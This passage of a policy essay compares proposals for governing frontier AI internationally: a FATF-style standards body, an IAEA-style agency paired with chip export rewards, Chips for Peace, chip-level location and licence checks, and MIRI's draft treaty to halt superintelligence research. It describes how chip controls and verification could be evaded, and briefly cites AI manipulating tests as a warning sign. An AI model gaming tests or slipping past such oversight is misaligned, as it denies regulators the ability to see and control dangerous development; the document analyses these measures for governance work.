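In an essay of 3 December 2026, Trager proposes a version of the idea that governments could set up within months. A summit or a meeting of ministers would found the body by declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF. The AI summit due in Geneva in June 2027 would be one opportunity. PYMNTS reports that LaForge and Orr already want middle powers to bring a shared safety agenda there.

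The body would publish standards for countries to write into their own laws, certify the countries that met them and flag those that did not. Members would agree to trade AI technology only with certified countries. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains ran through badly regulated places, and withhold chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. Trager also proposes that the body revise its standards quickly after incidents, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

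The standards themselves would be public, and so would the laws that put them into effect. Trager argues that nobody would need to send inspectors to California to learn whether the United States required companies to report AI incidents, because anyone could read its laws and executive orders. This is a real advantage over the nuclear model, since it would not require a country to open its laboratories to foreigners. It also limits what the body could find out, as four of the rules that the essay discusses show:

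| Possible rule | What the law would reveal | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report AI incidents | Whether the duty exists and who is exempt | Whether companies report everything |
| Outside experts must evaluate models | Which models need testing and who chooses the testers | How good the tests are |
| No models that pose serious biological risks | Whether there is a ban | Whether a laboratory has trained one |
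| AI may develop its successors only under close supervision | Whether the duty exists | How much of the work people actually supervise |

### What a check of the laws would miss

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* illustrates how such a check might work, with a scale for grading countries' rules on AI agents using public searches. A country needs only agent-specific policy arrangements for a B. For an A, it must also have rules on permissions or oversight, and its regulators must have acted. Grading this way is quick and cheap, and the requirement for action makes it harder to earn an A with laws that nobody applies. But one enforcement case does not show that most companies comply.

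American company law shows why assessors should read more than the statute. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners, which dealt with a weakness that the FATF had criticised for years. The rules for applying it later exempted companies formed in the United States, as well as American citizens and residents. The FATF's 2026 assessors noticed the exemptions, but someone who had read only the original law would have thought the problem was solved. An AI body would need to read the detailed rules and talk to the people who apply them, which takes more work than Trager's example suggests.

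The process would also take time. According to FATF (2026), its assessors visited the United States in March 2026, and the report came out in December. Canada's previous full assessment had been ten years earlier, and both countries then got three years to correct their main weaknesses. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. A new body could write rules as quickly as the FATF, but it would therefore need to assess countries far more often.

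Even frequent visits to regulators would not reveal a secret programme. The 2023 proposal leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because its authors expect such systems to need a different approach. The 2026 plan would not stop a secret state programme unless governments added chip tracking and on-site inspections. A country could therefore have excellent civilian rules, get its certificate and buy advanced chips, then use some of them in a military laboratory.

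Some of the most useful warning signs are also inside companies. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, thinks the United States and China could agree in advance on signs that AI was becoming dangerous faster than safeguards were improving. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) lists a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in computing. If these signs appeared, certain kinds of development would slow down or pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it. A law could require developers to report these signs, but reading the law would not be enough to find out whether any had appeared.

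### Does AI have an equivalent of the banks?

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* points out that the FATF's standards were voluntary only in theory, because markets punished countries on the black list. It argues that AI standards would need comparable enforcement. Trager sees companies that provide computing power as the nearest equivalent to banks. These companies would give the new body data on how frontier developers used their machines, and leading developers would share some information directly. If every member imposed the same duty, a cloud company that complied would not lose customers to a competitor in another member country.

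There are three main problems with the comparison:

- Banks can see who paid whom and how much. A cloud company knows who rented its chips and for how long, but may not know what they were computing, especially if the customer keeps its data and code confidential. It could still report an unusually large order, which would help to identify possible frontier training.
- The largest developers often own their data centres. Google, Meta and SpaceX would therefore be reporting on themselves, with no separate company to notice that something was wrong. Outside auditors could fill some of this gap, but governments would have to give them access.
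- Most international banks need access to dollars, so a threat from American regulators can change what a bank does in Africa or Asia. A developer that already has its chips and a trained model doesn't need a cloud company's permission to keep using them.

The method is more promising for new data centres in countries with no AI industry of their own. If a small state offered developers cheap electricity and no safety rules, chipmakers and cloud companies could refuse to operate there at little cost, much as a bank can give up a minor market. Listing the country might then stop it from becoming a refuge for developers avoiding regulation elsewhere. But if the same companies refused to do business with the United States, they would lose most of their customers and, in many cases, break the law in their home country.

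### Could anyone list the United States or China?

The United States and China both take part in the FATF and let other members assess them. According to FATF records, members discussed China's evaluation in February 2019, an American held the presidency until the middle of that year, and a Chinese official chaired the next plenary. This is encouraging for Trager's plan because both governments accept foreign scrutiny of their financial laws. Scrutiny of frontier AI is more sensitive, but a review of published laws would still be less demanding for them than inspections.

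In its latest report on the United States, published on 1 December 2026, the FATF found that the country met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations and gave it good marks in nine of the 11 areas of effectiveness. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the report's description of a "mature and highly capable" system with "longstanding gaps". Lawyers, accountants and estate agents still lack full anti-laundering duties, and criminals can hide behind anonymous companies. The FATF placed the United States under closer follow-up and gave it three years to fix the main problems.

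The FATF did not put the United States on the grey list. This was reasonable, because under the rules of the previous round of evaluations a country was normally considered for listing if it fell short on at least 20 recommendations, twice as many as the United States did. The report therefore doesn't prove that the FATF would protect a powerful country with much worse marks. Russia is a harder test. The FATF suspended its membership in 2023 for invading Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but in October 2026 the black list still contained only the same three countries. Russia was on the first list in 2000, when it was much weaker and not yet a member.

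Trager expects both leading AI countries to want permanent places in the core group that runs the new body. Neither would be exempt from the standards, but because the group would decide by consensus, each could block its own listing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the organisation proposed in 2023 could be independent of the United Nations, or even non-governmental. An independent group of experts could publish a bad rating without approval from the United States or China, but governments could ignore it.

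Membership is uncertain. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a US government wary of international forums and a Chinese government eager to shape their rules. They want the United States to take part for its own commercial benefit, since the country that writes the standards can make them easier for its companies to meet. That benefit might persuade the United States to join, but it would also give both countries a reason to argue for standards that suited their own developers. China also already has an alternative in WAICO. If WAICO began to issue its own certificates, a country on one body's list could seek approval from the other.

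Trager thinks the body would be worth creating even if the United States and China stayed out at first. Their companies might follow its standards to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, however, argues that middle powers can draft and legitimise standards but cannot enforce a pause in AI development. This objection, like Leicht's similar one, has less force against incident reporting and outside testing. If the body tried to stop American and Chinese companies from building more capable models, its members would have to be willing to cut off those companies' AI, and no bank or cloud company could make that decision for them.

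## An international AI agency with advanced chips as the reward for joining

Trager's proposed standards body would mainly check countries' laws. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that would also check companies and data centres, much as the IAEA checks reactors. He pairs this International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large numbers of advanced AI chips only to states that met the agency's safeguards. An outside country would have a reason to accept inspection, because it could not otherwise buy the hardware for frontier training.

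### From domestic rules to inspections

The plan starts with national laws that would apply extra rules to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any developer had used when Belfield wrote. A company would have to announce such a run in advance, protect the model against theft, report its large data centres and share the results of safety tests. These duties could grow stricter, and a company might eventually need a regulator's permission for a run. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from acquiring enough chips.

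The international agency would then develop in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share their data and test models together.
3. Governments use AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards.
4. The agency checks whether companies have kept their promises, first from published documents and later through remote, encrypted checks on chips.
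5. Auditors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips for tampering.

Meanwhile, the exporting countries would build the Secure Chips Agreement out of their existing export controls. They would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. Each holder would be responsible for its chips, and auditors would make random checks for missing ones. Manufacturers would later add security features to the chips. Members would refuse to supply states outside the agency only in the last phase.

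The early phases have gone less smoothly than Belfield hoped. His plan built partly on an American executive order that required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Testing by safety institutes is still voluntary, and the US government's temporary objection to British testing showed how easily one government can interrupt another's work. Belfield accepts that the plan may take decades. The IAEA took well over a decade to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections, but nuclear technology was changing much more slowly than AI is now.

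Belfield compares his export rule with Article III of the NPT, which bars members from supplying nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. But Article III requires safeguards only on the material involved in the sale, while the chip rule would depend on the whole country's conduct. The chip rule is closer to nuclear suppliers' later demand that buyers accept comprehensive safeguards, which the suppliers waived for India in 2008. A chip rule would also last only as long as the exporters agreed on it.

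The agency could not enforce the rule by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls belong to states and supplier groups, not to the IAEA, and that an AI agency would also depend on them. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds that great powers can block enforcement, as Russia did when it protected Syria in the Security Council. The Secure Chips Agreement partly avoids such vetoes, because a few exporting countries could withhold chips without a UN vote. But they could do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield expects an agency of American allies, probably without China, so at first the reward would work mainly on smaller countries that import their chips.

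### Which nuclear inspection tools carry over?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The assessment covers technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to use the tool and how soon they could start. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

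| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers and other open sources, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports from states, for example on trade in uranium ore | Voluntary reports from companies on incidents, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards | Medium, because companies must be willing |
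| A complete list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the chips, memory and network equipment in a data centre | Low, because no body has the power to demand it |

These ratings mostly measure what people could do soon, without an agency. Hardware lists therefore score badly, though they might become one of the most useful tools if an agency existed. Chips stay in racks and can carry serial numbers, so inspectors could check them against a list, much as they check fuel rods. The IAEA asks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* applies the same distinction to AI. Comparing a data centre's hardware with its list would show whether the declaration is correct for that site. An open-source database could help check whether the declaration is complete by revealing a site that the state had left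 out.

Nuclear methods of measuring danger carry over badly to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI model's capabilities have no physical equivalent. Testers of a frontier model may also need nearly as much skill as its developers, or they could miss an ability that the developers know how to bring out, whereas nuclear inspectors don't need to be as good at building bombs as the people they inspect.

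Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor the equipment and energy used in training. This is a good answer for large training runs but a weaker one for a model that someone has copied and modified with a few chips.

An AI agency would have fewer sites to inspect than the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Uppsala University, 2026). Belfield expects frontier rules to concern five to ten companies. The agency might need only a small staff, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists.

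### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, offers a similar bargain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort. To meet the last commitment, they could restrict exports of chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the parameters of dangerous models.

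An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, and members would also assess each other, as FATF members do. A state that fell short could lose its membership and with it access to frontier hardware and software. Most states willing to follow the rules could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

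He also admits that the plan works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that was paying for a military model, or wanted its leading company to win, might regulate leniently. A threat to expel such a member would be less convincing if the other members relied on its chips.

### Building the conditions into the chips

Exporters could also sell chips that enforce some of the conditions. The simplest such feature is a location check, in which a server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because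 a congested network could also cause it.

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that Nvidia has built such a check and offers it to customers as optional software. The company opposes making it compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which would make it compulsory, gained support in Congress in November 2026 and may become part of the annual defence bill.

Belfield also describes stronger features. Slower connections between chips would make it hard to combine them into a large training cluster. A chip could need a regularly renewed digital licence and slow down or stop without one. Governments could also share control, so that a large training run could start only after all of them had approved it.

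Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would put many of these functions in a separate processor attached to each AI chip. It would let other states verify how the owner had used the chip, or block uses that broke agreed rules. Countries might suspect a hidden back door, as Pakistan did with American nuclear locks, so Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly and publishing the reason for every design choice. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

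Inspectors would also watch the factories and closely examine a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If a saboteur altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 3,000 altered devices, it would be 95%. Sampling is therefore a fairly good defence against a secret training cluster, which would need thousands of altered chips, but a poor one against model theft, which might need only one altered device. The sample would include that device only 0.1% of the time, so inspectors would need other checks to find it.

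None of this would cover the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that companies have already bought, according to Epoch AI's sales data. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have governments gather existing chips at monitored sites, but it is meant to halt frontier development. A country that joined a milder agreement would probably expect to keep its existing chips where they were.

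### How valuable is access to American chips?

The supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making an AI chip. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The restrictions could also be narrow, since Belfield and his colleagues estimated that the chips they would cover made up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

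The United States came close to a conditional system in January 2025, when the Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Destinations and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures could get the best American models and large clusters of chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026.

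The United States has since attached different conditions to chip sales to China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. According to Baker McKenzie, a rule the next month required sellers to certify that American buyers had enough chips, have the exported chips tested in the United States and check who would use them. These conditions did not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, so the United States got no safeguards in return for access to the chips that Belfield would use as a reward.

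Reuters reports that the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 was by then two generations old. These sales suggest that older chips remain valuable to a country that cannot buy new ones, so a country might stock up before leaving an agreement. That would weaken Belfield's argument that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips because old ones soon stop being competitive.

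China's own chip supply is growing. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter. But its co-chief executive expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

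Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's in raw speed. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Huawei plans to release its Ascend 980 in 2029 with a speed of 7.2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) in a number format common in AI, compared with 17.5 for Nvidia's Rubin. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months. This suggests that the chip shortage is slowing them down.

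American chips will therefore probably remain attractive to China for several years, but the offer is likely to lose value as Chinese production improves. It could also lose value in other countries. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. If Huawei can supply those markets in quantity, a country the agency rejected could buy somewhat slower chips from China.

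### Three ways around a chip agreement

A company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that about 23% of China's AI compute is abroad and that Southeast Asia provides about three-quarters of this remote access. The United States already required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches, a rule that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the government had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service and therefore outside export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

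A US rule has restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a company from China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

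The limit is therefore strict, and the rule counts linked data centres together. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress thinks the rule could roughly halve China's remote access. Its success will depend on whether data-centre operators find out who really owns their customers. The rule also covers only chips subject to American export law, so it would not stop a Malaysian data centre from renting out Huawei chips.

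A country outside the agreement could also avoid needing chips for training by downloading an open-weight model. Belfield's domestic rules would let regulators in member countries stop companies there from publishing dangerous models, but they would not cover companies in non-member countries, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published many of their models. But a downloaded model may not match the best private ones, so a country that wanted to lead would still need chips.

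Better algorithms weaken both a chip agreement and detection by satellite, because they let a country train a given model with fewer chips. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and concedes that restricting chips encourages developers to look for such improvements.

Advanced chips would still be a useful reward for a country competing for the lead in AI, but a country that only wanted a particular dangerous ability might eventually have enough chips without joining.

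### Why outsiders might refuse the offer

A country that relies on American AI can lose access without breaking any agreement, as happened with Anthropic's best models in 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department cited national security and barred the company from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic therefore shut down both models entirely, though its older ones stayed available. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners.

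Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after an interruption of less than three weeks. The government may have had a real security concern, but foreign users had no say in the decision and could not regain access by following a published safety rule. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been making sure of the model's "alignment" with American interests, which offers little reassurance to countries whose interests differ.

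Owning chips gives a buyer more protection against being cut off, but a digital licence would remove this advantage because whoever issued it could switch the chips off from abroad. The agency could issue the licences itself and require several members' approval to withdraw one. The buyer would then depend less on Washington, but enforcement would be slower and easier to block.

Countries outside the agreement also have grounds to suspect that safeguards protect the American lead as well as public safety. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, advised the US government to attach safeguards to its data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia so that neither would overtake the United States in AI compute. Belfield expects large importers such as these to resent limits on their access. He acknowledges that his proposed agreement could face the same complaint of unfairness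 as the NPT.

The November rule partly supports this complaint. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American company in Malaysia may therefore get chips without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs, even if the competitor has an excellent record. One reasonable argument for the difference is that US authorities can more easily punish an American company. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

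Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) argues that tighter controls will push Asian countries to depend less on American technology and create openings for Chinese chipmakers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in saying so, but Huawei's plans for Malaysia fit the prediction. Belfield's agreement would treat these countries better than the current controls do, because they could earn access to chips by meeting a known standard. He makes the same point about China, which would at least have a way to get the restrictions loosened. To persuade countries to join, exporters would have to keep supplying any country that met the standard, even if it became a serious competitor.

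### Sharing the benefits, and the risk of spreading capability

Belfield and O'Keefe both want to offer more than the right to buy chips. Belfield's agency would promote AI as well as control it, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology, by helping members with skills and computing facilities. O'Keefe would require the countries that profit most from AI to contribute. Poorer members could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants these countries to help design the agreement from the start, partly because many people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes have fallen short. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions.

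Generous offers of chips would be expensive. Belfield mentions that a French commission proposed a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI. Inc. Russia puts the price of one current Huawei chip at about $37,000. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost $370 million, well over half of the fund, not counting buildings or electricity. xAI's Colossus data centre has 200,000 chips, 20 times as many.

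O'Keefe also warns that a country could accept shared chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. North Korea left the NPT with its reactor and fuel rods in much the same way. The risk depends on what the suppliers share:

| Benefit | If the recipient leaves | If the supplier ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model that runs abroad | It loses the model but keeps what it has learned | The recipient loses access at once |
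| Chips in the recipient's country | It keeps them, though any digital licences may expire | The same |
| A model's parameters | It keeps the model and can copy or modify it | The same |
| Training and cash | It keeps the skills and any money already paid | It gets no further help |

Recipients can therefore depend least on the benefits that are safest for suppliers to offer. CNAS recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. This could suit a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and schools, especially if several suppliers promised access so that no single government could end it. A country that wants its own frontier programme would gain little from this and would ask for chips or model parameters instead. If the members supplied them, they could help create another programme that they would then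 have to inspect.

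## The MIRI draft agreement and its measures against non-members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants to stop the frontier research that Belfield and O'Keefe would let continue under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States, China and any other members would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. If members believed that a project there was heading for superintelligence, they could sabotage or bomb it.

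The proposal builds on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a single project outside the agreement could defeat it. Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT or after leaving it, so an AI agreement that worked only as well as the NPT would not be enough.

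### What the draft would ban

Members would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because many of these are already public and nobody can recall them.

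The main limit is a hundred times lower than the one in Belfield's plan. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using these models, and the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit compute instead, and set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

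The draft also requires members to move most AI chips into declared, monitored buildings. The rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a banned run across thousands of small sites.

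### How long would 16 chips take to reach the limit?

Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 works with 8-bit numbers at half its theoretical speed, or about 990 trillion operations a second. The largest unmonitored cluster would then perform 16 × 990 trillion, or 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations a second:

- 10²² FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ = about 63 million seconds, or two years.

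At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a more cautious assumption, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years. A small cluster could therefore reach the banned level, but too slowly to be of much use. Larger clusters would reach it much faster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When members should have registered them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
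| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The dates come from an appendix. The last one conflicts with the draft's main text, which gives members only 120 days to register every covered cluster. Non-members would have no duty to register anything. A non-member with 1,000 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, could exceed the limit in under two weeks. The draft therefore depends much more on keeping chips out of non-member countries than on detecting data centres there.

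Better algorithms would make even 16 chips dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train the equal of a current 10²⁴ FLOP model in under a month. After a little over four years, they could train the equal of a current 10²⁶ FLOP model in two years. A reader of MIRI's explanation of the limits raised the more extreme possibility that superintelligence might need only 10²⁰ FLOP, in which case one H100 could train it in about 27 hours and no government could realistically enforce a ban.

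### Restrictions on research and researchers

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. The restrictions cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. A research division would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Applied work, such as drug discovery, could continue.

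Members would also have to stop their companies and citizens from helping banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying equipment. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would be responsible for stopping the part that happened on its territory.

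Few people can do this research at the highest level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In a post on non-members, MIRI argues that researchers who move abroad to do banned work should risk arrest, and that governments should discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states". It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, much as Western governments found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists.

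Paying researchers to stay is probably more practical than punishing them for leaving. Many AI researchers work outside their home countries, and those from non-member countries might go home. A publishing ban could also conflict with free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, and far more people know how to train an AI model than ever knew how to design a nuclear weapon.

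### How outsiders could undermine a halt

MIRI's post also lists ways in which non-members could weaken the agreement without building superintelligence themselves. Its answers combine rewards for joining with penalties for staying out:

| Problem | MIRI's answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A member secretly moves banned research to a non-member | A ban on assisting it anywhere, interviews with researchers, asylum for whistleblowers | Someone inside has to talk |
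| Researchers emigrate | The risk of arrest, travel advice, paid work in safer fields | Some would be going home |
| An outsider makes a dash for superintelligence | No chips, shared intelligence, then sanctions, cyber operations and disabled hardware | Members unsure of stopping it may join the race |
| Foreign companies undercut members' companies by ignoring safety costs | Import bans on their AI services, and supervised computing for members | Members' own customers lose cheaper services |
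| Outsiders improve algorithms or chips | Emergency changes to the limits, valid for 30 days without the governing council's approval | Lower limits bind only members |
| Watching outsiders costs too much for small members | The United States, China and other rich founders do most of the early monitoring | Both leading countries have to join early |

Access to computing is the main reward for joining. Members could buy AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision, and lower-income members would get technical help. Officials would normally block sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. MIRI expects non-members' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete, though the Chinese market for Nvidia's older chips suggests this could take years.

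The trade restrictions cover much more than AI chips. Members would need authorisation to sell a non-member any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. This would put great pressure on a small country, but also give it the kind of grievance that India had against the NPT. Non-members could still rent supervised chips in member countries, so their hospitals and companies would not necessarily lose all access to AI. Members could also end these rentals if they needed more pressure.

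Whistleblowers could help expose a hidden project that satellites missed. Members would offer asylum to them and their families, and non-disclosure agreements could not prevent them from reporting. These protections go further than the nuclear safeguards system, which does not protect informants from their own governments. They would be most useful if researchers shared MIRI's fear of superintelligence, since a scientist who thought the project was harmless would have less reason to report it.

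Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Its status raises the same problem under the NPT, and it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories. An outsider willing to accept safeguards might therefore be able to do so without joining the agreement.

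### Would force against a non-member be legal?

The draft would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take against non-members, but it would not oblige them to take such measures themselves. Under Article XII, a member would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or time was short, it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the operation to overthrow a government or take territory.

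The draft requires "credible evidence" that a project aims at superintelligence before a country may attack it, but it assumes this aim whenever someone exceeds the training limits without permission. A country that trained its own equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 to improve translation could therefore become a target, although people have used the original for nearly two years without disaster. Any response would have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing such a project, but the attacker would make that judgement and the Executive Council would review it only afterwards. Since the council would initially consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, either could probably block a finding against itself.

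A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never accepted it. As Carayannis and Draper note, the UN Charter requires states to refrain from force but allows self-defence and military measures endorsed by the Security Council. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could develop too quickly for states to wait. Like the middle-power proposal, this argument treats research as an armed attack. That is hard to defend even to lawyers who would let a state strike first when an attack is imminent. Israel said it had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

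The draft's precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the 2025 strikes on Iran, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010. These cases show that governments do attack weapons programmes, but not that this is lawful. Iran and Iraq had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the cases are weak precedents for attacking a state that never accepted any limits.

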